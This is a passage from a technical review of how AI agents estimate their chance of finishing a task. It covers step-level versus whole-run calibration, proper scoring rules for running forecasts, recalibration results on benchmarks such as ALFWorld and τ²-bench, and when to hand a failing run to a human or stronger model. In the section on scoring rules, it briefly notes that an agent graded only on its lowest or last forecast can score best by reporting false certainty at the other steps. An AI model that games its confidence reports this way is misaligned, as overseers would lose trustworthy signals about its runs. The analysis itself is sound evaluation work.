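$$2\;\mathbb E_{\text{trial}}\bigl[\ell(x,a,y)\,\mathbf 1[a=h(x)]\bigr].$$

This is importance sampling for a single decision, with each patient given a weight of 0 or 2. Researchers can use one trial to evaluate many rules.

To find out whether a prognostic model does more good than harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial that randomly chooses which doctors get access to the model. With the invented numbers, 45% of patients would survive under doctors who used it and 55% under the others. The trial would reveal the harm even though the model's AUROC was higher where doctors used it. But according to the paper, the monitoring plans of American and European medical regulators focus mostly on predictive performance.

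Comparing survival before and after deployment is cheaper but less reliable. If a new drug arrived in the same month and raised survival without radiotherapy from 20% to 40%, the comparison would show no harm. Researchers can also estimate treatment effects from ordinary records, but hidden confounders may bias the result, as in the sepsis studies. This method also requires treated and untreated patients of each kind, and the hospital's original records contain no untreated patients.

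*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that a prophecy can block learning even if it does not change the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. In the records, this death looks the same as the death of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so neither death shows whether the doctors were right.

As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. If the data consist of 100 treated patients from before deployment and 100 untreated patients from after it, all with fast-growing tumours, halving the weight of the later group gives a forecast of 33%, which is not the survival rate with radiotherapy or without it. The article also suggests looking separately at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those cases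 contain information about the treatment, but the doctors probably had a reason to make an exception, such as a patient who looked stronger than the records suggested.

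## Confidence in a step and confidence in the whole task

A cancer prognosis guides one decision, but an agent makes many during a task. At each one, it can state how likely its next step is to be right and how likely the whole task is to succeed. Methods for single answers already produce a confidence for each step, but Lin and colleagues show that calculating the task's chance of success from those step confidences can fail even if they are all perfectly calibrated.

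### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated task

Let $Y_t=1$ if step $t$ succeeds, and let $c_t$ be the agent's confidence in that step. *Step-level calibration* is ordinary calibration applied to single steps: $\Pr(Y_t=1\mid c_t=p)=p$. Let $Y=1$ if the whole task succeeds, and let $\hat R_t$ be the agent's estimate, at checkpoint $t$ of the run, of the probability that it will. *Trajectory-level calibration* requires

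$$\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat R_t=r)=r$$

for each checkpoint separately, among the runs that get that far. An agent that is too cautious at step 1 and too confident at step 20 fails this test, even if its errors cancel on average.

Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. The agent states a confidence of 1/2 in each step, which is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 1/4. The task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, but never if step 1 needs heads and step 2 needs tails. The agent's confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can give the correct probability of success in both.

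What they leave out is the correlation $\rho$ between the steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is $0.81+0.5\times0.3\times0.3=0.855$. Whatever the correlation, this probability must be between 0.8 (the failures never coincide) and 0.9 (they always do), so multiplying the two step probabilities, which assumes independence, is off by at most 0.09. With twenty steps at 0.9, the probability that all succeed can be anything from 0 to 0.9, while the product is 0.12.

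### The multiplication that does work

The chain rule of probability gives an exact product. Let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ succeeds *given that all earlier steps did*. The probability $R$ that every step succeeds is then

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t .$$

In the example with two steps at 0.9, $q_2=0.855/0.9=0.95$, and $0.9\times0.95$ gives the correct 0.855. An agent's ordinary confidence in a step is not $q_t$, because the agent often doesn't know whether its earlier steps were right.

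How wrong is the product of the ordinary success rates $p_t$? Replacing each $p_k$ with $q_k$, one at a time, changes the product by at most $|q_k-p_k|$, because all the other factors are at most 1. The first step needs no replacement, so

$$\Bigl|R-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr|\le\sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|,\qquad q_k=p_k+\rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1}\, .$$

Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps all succeed, $\sigma_k^2=p_k(1-p_k)$ is the variance of $Y_k$, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and success at all earlier steps. For the two steps at 0.9, the bound is 0.05 and the actual error is 0.045.

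The factor $\sqrt{1/R_{k-1}-1}$ makes the bound useless for long tasks. It is 1/3 when the chance of a clean record is 0.9, but 2.5 after nineteen steps, when that chance has fallen to 0.135. Lin and colleagues calculate that for twenty such steps the bound exceeds 1, the most two probabilities can differ, once the correlation reaches about 0.13. The $q_k$ also become hard to measure, because only about 135 of 1,000 runs would still have a clean record after nineteen steps.

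If success on earlier steps makes the next step more likely to succeed, multiplying the true success rates of the steps underestimates the chance of completing the whole task. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences, however, often gives a far too high estimate, because the agent is overconfident at each step. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by giving Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions. When it answered school mathematics problems in a single conversation, it got 78% of the problems right and 42% of the chains entirely right. The product of the true success rates was 0.37, and the product of the stated confidences was 0.84. Overconfidence therefore added 0.47 to the estimate, and correlation between the answers' success offset only 0.05 of that. In the other three conditions, which used trivia questions or separate conversations, the correlation was close to zero.

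When questions are unrelated, an error on one is unlikely to cause errors on others. For a more realistic test, Lin and colleagues used the household tasks of ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a hand-coded planner that can find a route to the goal from the current situation, and a step counted as correct unless it made that route longer. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of 134 games. At step 20, the product of the individual steps' success rates was 0.49, while the share of runs still going that had no incorrect steps was 0.62. The gap of 0.13 was within the bound of 0.23. At step 50, the product was 0.14 and the share was 0.27, and the bound had grown to 0.76.

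Part of this gap arises simply because some games are harder than others. Since the agents played most games several times, Lin and colleagues could also measure the correlation within a game. It depended heavily on what counted as a correct step:

| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the remaining route | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
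| the environment allows the action | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.33) |
| it makes progress towards the goal | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.40) |

Brackets contain 95% intervals. Under the most lenient label, 96% of Llama's steps were correct, so there were few failures from which to estimate a correlation. Under the two stricter labels, the correctness of one step is clearly linked to that of the next.

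### Steps that can be repaired

An agent can complete a task even if some of its steps fail. Suppose a web service responds to half of all requests, and an agent repeats its request until it gets a response. If the third request works, the product of the three calibrated confidences, each 0.5, is 0.125, although the agent now has what it needed. The chain rule still gives the probability that every step succeeds, but the probability of completing the task is higher because the agent can retry. Lin and colleagues state that their coin example and their bound apply to task success only if a failed step can never be repaired.

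They also consider a different label, under which a step succeeds if *the task can still succeed afterwards*. A failed request counts as a success if the agent can repeat it. In the τ-bench run where an agent exchanged one item and so lost the customer's only chance to exchange a second, the exchange counts as a failure even though it worked. By definition, the whole task succeeds exactly when every step does.

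This label removes only part of the mismatch between steps and task, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it removes the mismatch entirely. If the two steps need opposite results from the coin, success is never possible, so a confidence of 1/2 in step 1 is no longer calibrated. But if both steps need heads, each still counts as a success half the time. A confidence of 1/2 is then still calibrated for both steps, and the product is still 1/4, although the task succeeds with probability 1/2. The confidences multiply to the task's probability of success only if each one is the probability that success remains possible *given that it was possible one step earlier*, which here means 1/2 and then 1.

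The label is also unavailable while the agent is working. To know that the exchange was a mistake, the agent would have had to know that the customer wanted to exchange something else. Estimating whether a task can still succeed is much the same problem as forecasting whether the whole task will succeed, which the step labels were supposed to make easier. Even ordinary step labels are scarce. *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found labels for every turn in only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks.

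In the ALFWorld runs, steps and outcomes were only loosely connected. Qwen's first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run and Llama's about a fifth, and both models had stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later recovered, meaning that its remaining route was as short as before the mistake. But Qwen completed the task in only 10% of them and Llama in 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used up in undoing the mistake. That is plausible, though agents probably also make more mistakes on tasks they would have failed anyway.

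Many runs also failed without any wrong step. The published rates imply that about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed runs had no wrong steps under the lenient label. Under that label, an agent that wanders around the kitchen without getting further from its goal makes no mistakes, but it still fails when it runs out of steps.

How useful a forecast is also depends on whether a mistake can be repaired. Suppose two agents each have a 60% chance of success. One has opened the wrong file, and asking the user a question would raise its chance to 95%. The other has already sent an email to the wrong person, and asking a question can't undo that. A rule that calls in a human whenever the forecast drops below 70% would do so for both agents. Lin and colleagues therefore separate the risk of failure from the *intervention advantage*, the expected benefit of stepping in compared with letting the agent continue.

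### Checking the forecast along the way

A forecast for the whole task avoids the problem of step labels because an evaluator can compare it with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues propose a *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, which applies the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) formula to one forecast from each checkpoint of every run, paired with that run's outcome. Evaluators must resample whole runs to compute confidence intervals, since all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome.

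Pooling checkpoints from different steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 50% chance of success. Of 100 runs, 60 succeed, so the forecast at step 1 is 10 points too low. Fifty runs are still going at step 5, and 15 of them will succeed, so the forecast at that step is 20 points too high. Across both steps, 75 of the 150 checkpoints come from runs that succeed, which is exactly 50%, so the pooled error is zero.

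Something similar happened when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, stating at every step how likely its final answer was to be correct:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean forecast | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
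| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 |

The pooled calibration error was 0.125. The runs that continue beyond step 3 are mostly the ones in trouble, and the model lowered its forecasts for them by far too little. Correcting all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the pooled error to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 grew to 0.41. A user who relied on the corrected forecasts would be misled about the runs that most needed attention.

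All four models in the study were overconfident late in their runs. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 30 points too high to 83 points too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, was overconfident from the start. It answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, but its pooled calibration error was 0.248, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B.

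Both ALFWorld agents were underconfident about their individual steps, increasingly so towards the end of a run. By then, Qwen's confidence in its steps was 31 points too low, while its confidence in the task was 42 points too high. Some of the underconfidence is due to the lenient label, which counted a step as correct even if it achieved nothing. Even so, an evaluator cannot infer the calibration of one kind of confidence from the other.

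Lin and colleagues also asked whether the forecasts contained more information than a simple count of steps. Their baseline was a logistic regression that received only the step number. Each cell gives the pooled calibration error, followed by AUROC:

| Run | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125; 0.591 | 0.084; 0.630 | 0.046; 0.562 |
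| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209; 0.533 | 0.193; 0.732 | 0.021; 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650; 0.293 | 0.093; 0.662 | 0.009; 0.768 |

The baseline had an advantage because it was fitted to outcomes on the same tasks. When the stated forecasts were corrected in a similar way, their calibration was about as good as the baseline's, but they still ranked checkpoints worse on ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, the differences between the stated forecast and the baseline were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini, whose runs were short and uniform, the step number ranked checkpoints no better than chance, and the stated forecast ranked them significantly better.

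The ALFWorld result is less damning than it looks. A failed run usually lasts all 50 steps and a successful one ends early, so most late checkpoints belong to failures, and the step number separates failures from successes well. But the baseline assigns every run the same probability at a given step, so an operator can't use it to find out which of ten agents at step 20 needs help.

The same mixing of early and late checkpoints affects Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Lin and colleagues conclude from this figure that a monitor would do better to ignore the forecast than to trust it. However, Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 early on to more than 0.8 at the end, while the success rate of the surviving runs fell. These opposite trends alone could push the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the forecast ranked the runs correctly at each step. Comparing runs at the same step would show whether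 it did.

A baseline must also use only information that would be available to a live monitor. On HotpotQA, adding the final length of the run raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but that length is unknown until the run ends.

### Does uncertainty add up?

Other methods combine the uncertainty of the steps without claiming that the result is a probability of success. Lin and colleagues describe SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) as computing a weighted sum $\sum_t w_tu_t$ of the uncertainty $u_t$ at each step, with learned weights that count an uncertain step more heavily in a critical situation. UProp samples alternative courses of action and adds up the uncertainty at each decision that comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

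Oh and colleagues object that in such methods every step increases the total uncertainty, whatever kind of action it is. If a customer's request fits four flights equally well, the agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about which one to book. It asks whether the customer prefers the morning or the evening, and either answer leaves two flights, which reduces the uncertainty to one bit. But a method that adds up the uncertainty of every action and reply adds a bit for the answer, because the agent couldn't predict it.

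They propose a sum with a switch. If the agent obtains relevant and reliable information from a user or a tool, turn $i$ contributes

$$-\,\text{Info}(O_i;O_0\mid \text{rest of the history}),$$

the information that the reply $O_i$ carries about the original request $O_0$. Any other turn adds the uncertainty of its action and of the reply. The term for useful turns seems to measure the wrong thing, since what the agent lacks is knowledge of the customer's intention, not of the words in the request. "On Tuesday" may settle which flight to book while revealing almost nothing about the sentence "I'd like to fly to Paris".

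The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A longer run can unfold in more ways, so uncertainty about its exact course accumulates. But a user wants to know whether the run will succeed, and uncertainty about that can rise or fall. An agent may be unsure which of three good hotels to suggest when any of them would satisfy the customer, or it may choose a bad one without hesitation.

On τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues found that averaging the uncertainty of an agent's actions did not reliably distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. This supports their criticism of simple averages, but also means that falling uncertainty is not in itself a good sign. In the published version of the paper, they present the dynamics of uncertainty as one of four open challenges.

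### Which measures carry over to tool use

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether confidence measures designed for single answers can predict whether a whole run succeeds. They used five models and four sets of tasks: the retail, airline and telecom domains of τ²-bench and the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a test of function calling. For every task they recorded one main run and three extra runs with more randomness, then calculated how well each measure separated successful main runs from failed ones.

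| Type of measure | Extra cost per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words in each action | none | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | one model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between runs on the actions taken | three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between runs on the final message | three more runs | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | three more runs, three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

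The means use whichever variant did best for each model and set of tasks, which inflates the scores of types with several variants. Agreement on actions had four variants and self-assessment had two, so the difference between 0.705 and 0.691 means little.

Word probabilities carried over poorly to whole tasks, even though they offered the most variants to choose from. They require a rule for combining the turns, and no rule worked for every model and task set. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23. Of the 240 combinations of measure, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Two rules modelled on SAUP did no better. The stronger one averaged 0.43 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.53 for using only the last turn. Bouchard and Chauhan had to adapt SAUP to their data, so this is not a test of the original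 method.

Asking the model whether its run had succeeded worked well on BFCL-v4, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. On the airline tasks, the same question produced AUROCs between 0.23 and 0.66. The model answered after its final action, with the whole transcript available, so even the good results do not show that it could have given a warning during the run.

Agreement between runs has a different weakness, which is that an agent can fail consistently. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and AUROC fell to 0.34. Runs can be repeated only when their actions have no lasting effects, so the method doesn't work for tasks such as sending an email.

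An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the transcript fixed and resample only the next action at each turn. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks and got an AUROC of at most 0.59. An agent may still fail even if it would repeat nearly all its actions when resampled. The exact figures are uncertain, since there were 50 airline tasks and most of the study's results have intervals of around ±0.10. They recommend rechecking any measure for each new model and type of task.

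## Scoring and training an agent's running estimate of success

Before anyone can score or improve an agent's confidence in a whole task, they have to settle what the number should equal at each step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the target as

$$q_t=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(Y=1\mid h_t),$$

the probability that the task will eventually succeed, given the history $h_t$ and the policy $\pi$ that the agent is following. One could measure it by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting the successes. It depends on the policy as much as on the situation, since a half-finished task may be easy for a strong agent and hopeless for a weak one.

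This probability can rise or fall during a run. Suppose a shopping agent starts with a 50% chance of success. Half of its searches find a suitable product, which raises the chance to 80%, and the other half don't, which lowers it to 20%. The agent then opens a product page. After a good search, the chance rises to 90% three times out of four. The rest of the time, the page reveals a problem, such as a missing size, and the chance falls to 50%. After a bad search, the chance falls to 10% three times out of four. The rest of the time, the agent gets lucky and the chance returns to 50%.

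At each step, the current value is the average of the possible next values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the value has a 75% chance of moving to 0.9 and a 25% chance of moving to 0.5, it is now $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.5=0.8$. An agent that expects its estimate to fall on average should therefore lower it now.

### A score for every forecast in the run

The *Trajectory Proper Score* (TPS) of Raghu and colleagues grades all the forecasts in a run against the final outcome:

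$$\text{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,S(F_t,Y).$$

Here $F_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule, written so that higher is better. The weights $w_t$ are positive, and the evaluator fixes them in advance. The default is $w_t=2(T-t+1)/\bigl(T(T+1)\bigr)$, which favours early forecasts because they leave more time to act. For three steps the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With the Brier version, $S=-(F_t-Y)^2$, a shopping agent that forecasts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and then succeeds scores

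$$-\left(\tfrac12\times0.25+\tfrac13\times0.04+\tfrac16\times0.01\right)=-0.14 .$$

An agent gets the best expected score only by reporting $q_t$ at every step. Given the history at step $t$, any other report $F_t$ lowers the expected Brier term by $(F_t-q_t)^2$. These losses are never negative and the weights are positive, so the total loss is zero only if $F_t=q_t$ at every step. The steps don't have to be independent, because expected values add even when all the terms depend on the same outcome.

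The next table compares four forecasting methods for the shopping agent. AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) use each run's average forecast, and ECE has one bin for each distinct average. The last column is an ordinary Brier score (lower is better) for the lowest forecast in each run.

| Forecasts | Expected TPS | AUROC | ECE | Brier score of lowest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true probability | −0.200 | 0.875 | 0.150 | 0.201 |
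| Always 0.5 | −0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Half the true probability | −0.275 | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| 1 at the first two steps, then the truth | −0.438 | 0.875 | 0.333 | 0.130 |

Halving every forecast leaves AUROC unchanged but lowers TPS below the score for always forecasting 0.5. The constant forecast gets the best ECE, although it doesn't distinguish between runs. The truthful forecasts have an ECE of 0.15 because averaging a run's forecasts mixes what was known early with what was known late. For example, forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.73, but runs with those forecasts succeed 90% of the time. Computing calibration error separately at each checkpoint, as Lin and colleagues recommend, avoids this mixing, but a forecaster that always reports the average success rate for that step still gets a perfect score.

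Some methods summarise a run by its lowest forecast. An agent graded on that number scores best by forecasting certain success at the first two steps, because those forecasts then never affect the score. If only the last forecast counts, the agent can make any earlier forecasts without changing its score.

The experiments by Raghu and colleagues depart from their theorem by computing the weights from each run's final length, which nobody knows at step 1 and which often depends on the outcome. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success, and successful runs take three steps while failed ones take nine. The first forecast then has a weight of 1/2 in successful runs and 1/5 in failed ones, so the agent gets the best expected score by reporting 71% instead of 50%. Weights that depend only on the step number would avoid this problem.

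### What recalibration changes

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 201 completed conversations from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The agent, based on Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in 44% of them but nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. The team fitted a logistic curve to each half of the conversations and used it to correct the stated confidences in the other half. The correction changed the three usual values to roughly 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

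AUROC changed by 0.010, about 0.3 standard errors. TPS with the logarithmic score, which is $\ln F_t$ after a success and $\ln(1-F_t)$ after a failure, improved by 5.67 nats, about 43 standard errors. The exact size of that improvement means little because it depends on the cut-off the team chose. A forecast of 1.00 followed by a failure would score minus infinity, so the team replaced 1.00 with 0.999999, which scores −13.8. The Brier version of TPS needs no cut-off, and it also improved greatly, from −0.543 to −0.243.

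However, always forecasting 44% would have scored −0.247. Recalibration made the forecasts usable as probabilities, but they still contained almost no information about individual conversations. The agent had become no better at telling good runs from bad ones, as the AUROC had correctly indicated.

### Runs without an outcome

Some runs stop before anyone can say whether they succeeded. Of 500 WebShop runs, 163 finished, 145 hit a limit of 30 steps, and 192 ended because the agent wrote output that the software couldn't read. Raghu and colleagues set the 192 aside. Scoring only finished runs would also have discarded the 145 that hit the limit, which were 47% of the remaining 308. Those 145 runs were about three times as long as the finished ones, probably because the tasks were harder, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

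If a run stops at step $Z$, the evaluator can replace the unknown outcome with its probability and score each earlier forecast as

$$q_Z\,S(F_t,1)+(1-q_Z)\,S(F_t,0).$$

Truthful reporting then remains the best strategy for the observed steps if two conditions hold. For a given task, the time of the stop must not depend on when the run would have ended on its own. The stop must also reveal nothing about the outcome that the history doesn't already show. A fixed step limit satisfies both conditions. A monitor that halts runs because they seem to be failing violates the first, and unreadable output violates the second because it suggests that the agent was in trouble. The second violation matters in WebShop, where runs with unreadable output outnumbered finished ones.

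The evaluator rarely knows $q_Z$. For WebShop, the team set it to zero, which counts every unfinished run as a failure. The average logarithmic score rose from −0.816 to −0.657, although the forecasts hadn't changed. After recalibration the forecasts averaged below 50%, so adding presumed failures raised their score.

Zero can be far from the true chance of success for a run that hits its step limit. On HotpotQA, the team resumed runs that had hit a seven-step limit, continuing each up to ten times. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, an average of 24% of the continuations succeeded. Two thirds of these runs never succeeded, but almost a quarter succeeded in more than half of their continuations.

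These outcomes are missing, and the correction matters, only if the agent will get more steps in use than it got in the test. If users will also cut the agent off after 30 steps, a run that reaches the limit has failed, and zero is the correct outcome to record.

### Three ways to produce the estimate

TPS only scores forecasts, so a separate method has to produce them. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduced one called *Holistic Trajectory Calibration*. It computes 48 statistics from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote, such as how these probabilities changed between steps, how steady they were within a step, and their values at the beginning and end of the run. A logistic regression trained on runs with known outcomes turns the statistics into a probability of success.

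On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this method had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.454 for the agent's stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.593 for stated confidence. Much of the gain in calibration comes from fitting to known outcomes, since a standard one-parameter correction reduced the ECE of the average word probability from 0.414 to 0.136.

A calibrator trained on one kind of task can be badly calibrated on another. One trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, a very difficult exam, whereas one trained on HLE had an ECE of 0.031. The two separated successes from failures about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644, so the difference in ECE probably arose because the agents' success rates on the two datasets differ. Training on seven datasets together worked better. On GAIA, which was not among the seven,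 the resulting calibrator had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself, though its AUROC was worse. The method needs word probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained the agent to state better forecasts. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each task six times, and every step was labeled with the outcome of its attempt. The reward for each step was based on $1-(c_t-Y)^2$, where $c_t$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is the outcome, so training worked much like a Brier-based TPS with equal weights. On live ALFWorld tasks, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward, while the success rate stayed at about 20%.

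Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs are longer, and an agent that always stated 5.7% would have had an ECE near zero. Two of the four reward versions also included a term that pulled confidence towards 50%, and these had the larger errors. In the simpler of the two, an agent certain to fail would have earned the most by stating 14%.

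The forecasts did become more informative early in a run. Among the most confident 10% of forecasts from the first three steps, the share that preceded success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara traced the gain to recognising which *tasks* the agent would fail. He found no improvement on ALFWorld in distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, although at most 13 tasks allowed this comparison. On TextWorld, another set of text games, the forecasts did improve in this respect over the first three steps. Training there also raised the agent's success rate from 15% to 26%, so the probability it was learning to forecast changed during training.

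In a separate test on recorded runs, training raised the forecast's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. A baseline that used only the step number and output length scored higher than the trained forecast on ALFWorld (0.79) and TextWorld (0.86), but lower on WebShop (0.80).

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent succeeded without using training or word probabilities. After a run, a language model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims that must all be true. If the task was to fix a function that computes averages, the claims might be that the repaired loop processes every item exactly once and that the repair introduced no new bugs. The model then collects evidence from the transcript for and against each claim, and notes what the agent never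 checked. A model rates each claim separately, and the product of the ratings is the confidence in the whole task.

King and colleagues tested this on software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks that require special skills (SkillsBench). Each cell gives ECE, followed by AUROC:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
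| Asking a model directly | 0.18; 0.66 | 0.49; 0.60 | 0.41; 0.65 |
| Another model's probability for the last action | 0.10; 0.47 | 0.22; 0.61 | 0.16; 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09; 0.57 | 0.13; 0.62 | 0.11; 0.65 |

The second row shows that a low ECE can be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, the probability that another model assigned to the agent's last action had almost as low an ECE as the graphs, but it ranked runs no better than chance. Its ECE was low because its average, 0.69, was close to the agents' success rate of 73%.

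The graphs do not always rank runs well either. On runs by Claude Code, a programming agent, their AUROC was 0.54, whereas asking directly gave 0.64. In such a case, the graphs are better for estimating how many of 100 runs will fail, but asking directly is better for choosing which ten to check.

Multiplying the ratings assumes that the claims are independent, but steps decided by the same coin are not. Multiplying may work partly because it lowers inflated ratings. For example, five claims rated at 95% each give 77%. When King and colleagues built the graph but asked for a single overall confidence, ECE was 0.35. Multiplying the separate ratings instead reduced it to 0.10.

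### When low confidence triggers an action

Holistic Trajectory Calibration and the graphs were tested on completed runs. A forecast during the run, such as Hathidara's, can also guide what happens next. Existing systems use low confidence to trigger reflection, questions to the user or a handover to a stronger model, according to *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026). But such a trigger changes the policy and therefore the probability of success.

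If a stronger model takes over the low-confidence runs and usually succeeds, retraining the forecast on the new records can start the same cycle as with the heart-drug forecasts. Developers can avoid this by defining the forecast as the chance of success *if the agent continues alone*. To keep checking that forecast, they have to let the agent finish a random share of the low-confidence runs without the stronger model.

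Intervening can also lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. Whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

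If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failures that become successes and $d$ the share of successes that become failures, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on ALFWorld, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B had $p=0.89$, $r=0.12$ and $d=0.56$. Its failure rate was above the threshold of 0.82, and in the full test the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Some of the 56% is ordinary variation between runs. If an agent succeeds at random one time in ten, repeating its successful runs without any intervention would turn 90% of them into failures.

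### Failure risk and the value of intervening

As with the wrongly sent email, whether to intervene depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the calibrated risk of failure. Suppose two agents have each written a letter to a customer, and each letter has a 20% chance of containing a mistake. One agent is about to save its letter as a draft, and the other is about to send it. A human check costs \$5 and finds every mistake. Correcting a mistake in the draft later costs \$10, while a mistake in the sent letter costs \$200. Without a check, the expected cost is \$2 for the draft and \$40 for the sent letter, so only the second is worth checking. Once the agent has sent the letter, the risk is still 20%, but a check can no longer prevent the damage.

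In symbols, the intervention advantage is

$$Q_i(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

where the two terms are the expected results, after costs, of intervention $i$ and of continuing from history $h$. For the check, it is −\$3 for the draft, +\$35 just before sending and −\$5 afterwards.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on ALFWorld. They replayed runs to the same point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of situations and quitting in 48%. Recalibration cannot separate these two groups, because it gives situations with the same forecast the same new forecast. It reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the *regret*, or average shortfall from the best option,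 stayed at 0.318.

Changing the training target helped far more. With the same inputs and type of model, predicting the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure reduced regret from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over, a controller trained on the results of the different options handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while one based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%.

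The benefit depends on having an intervention that works. On HotpotQA, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Even in the live ALFWorld test, the better controller scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately, because a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added. Training also requires an environment where developers can return to the same point and try every option, which is hardest to arrange for actions that can't be undone.

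When a task can be restarted, it may be better to let the run finish and start again if it ends in low confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared this with intervening during the run. Restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks, with a similar number of steps.

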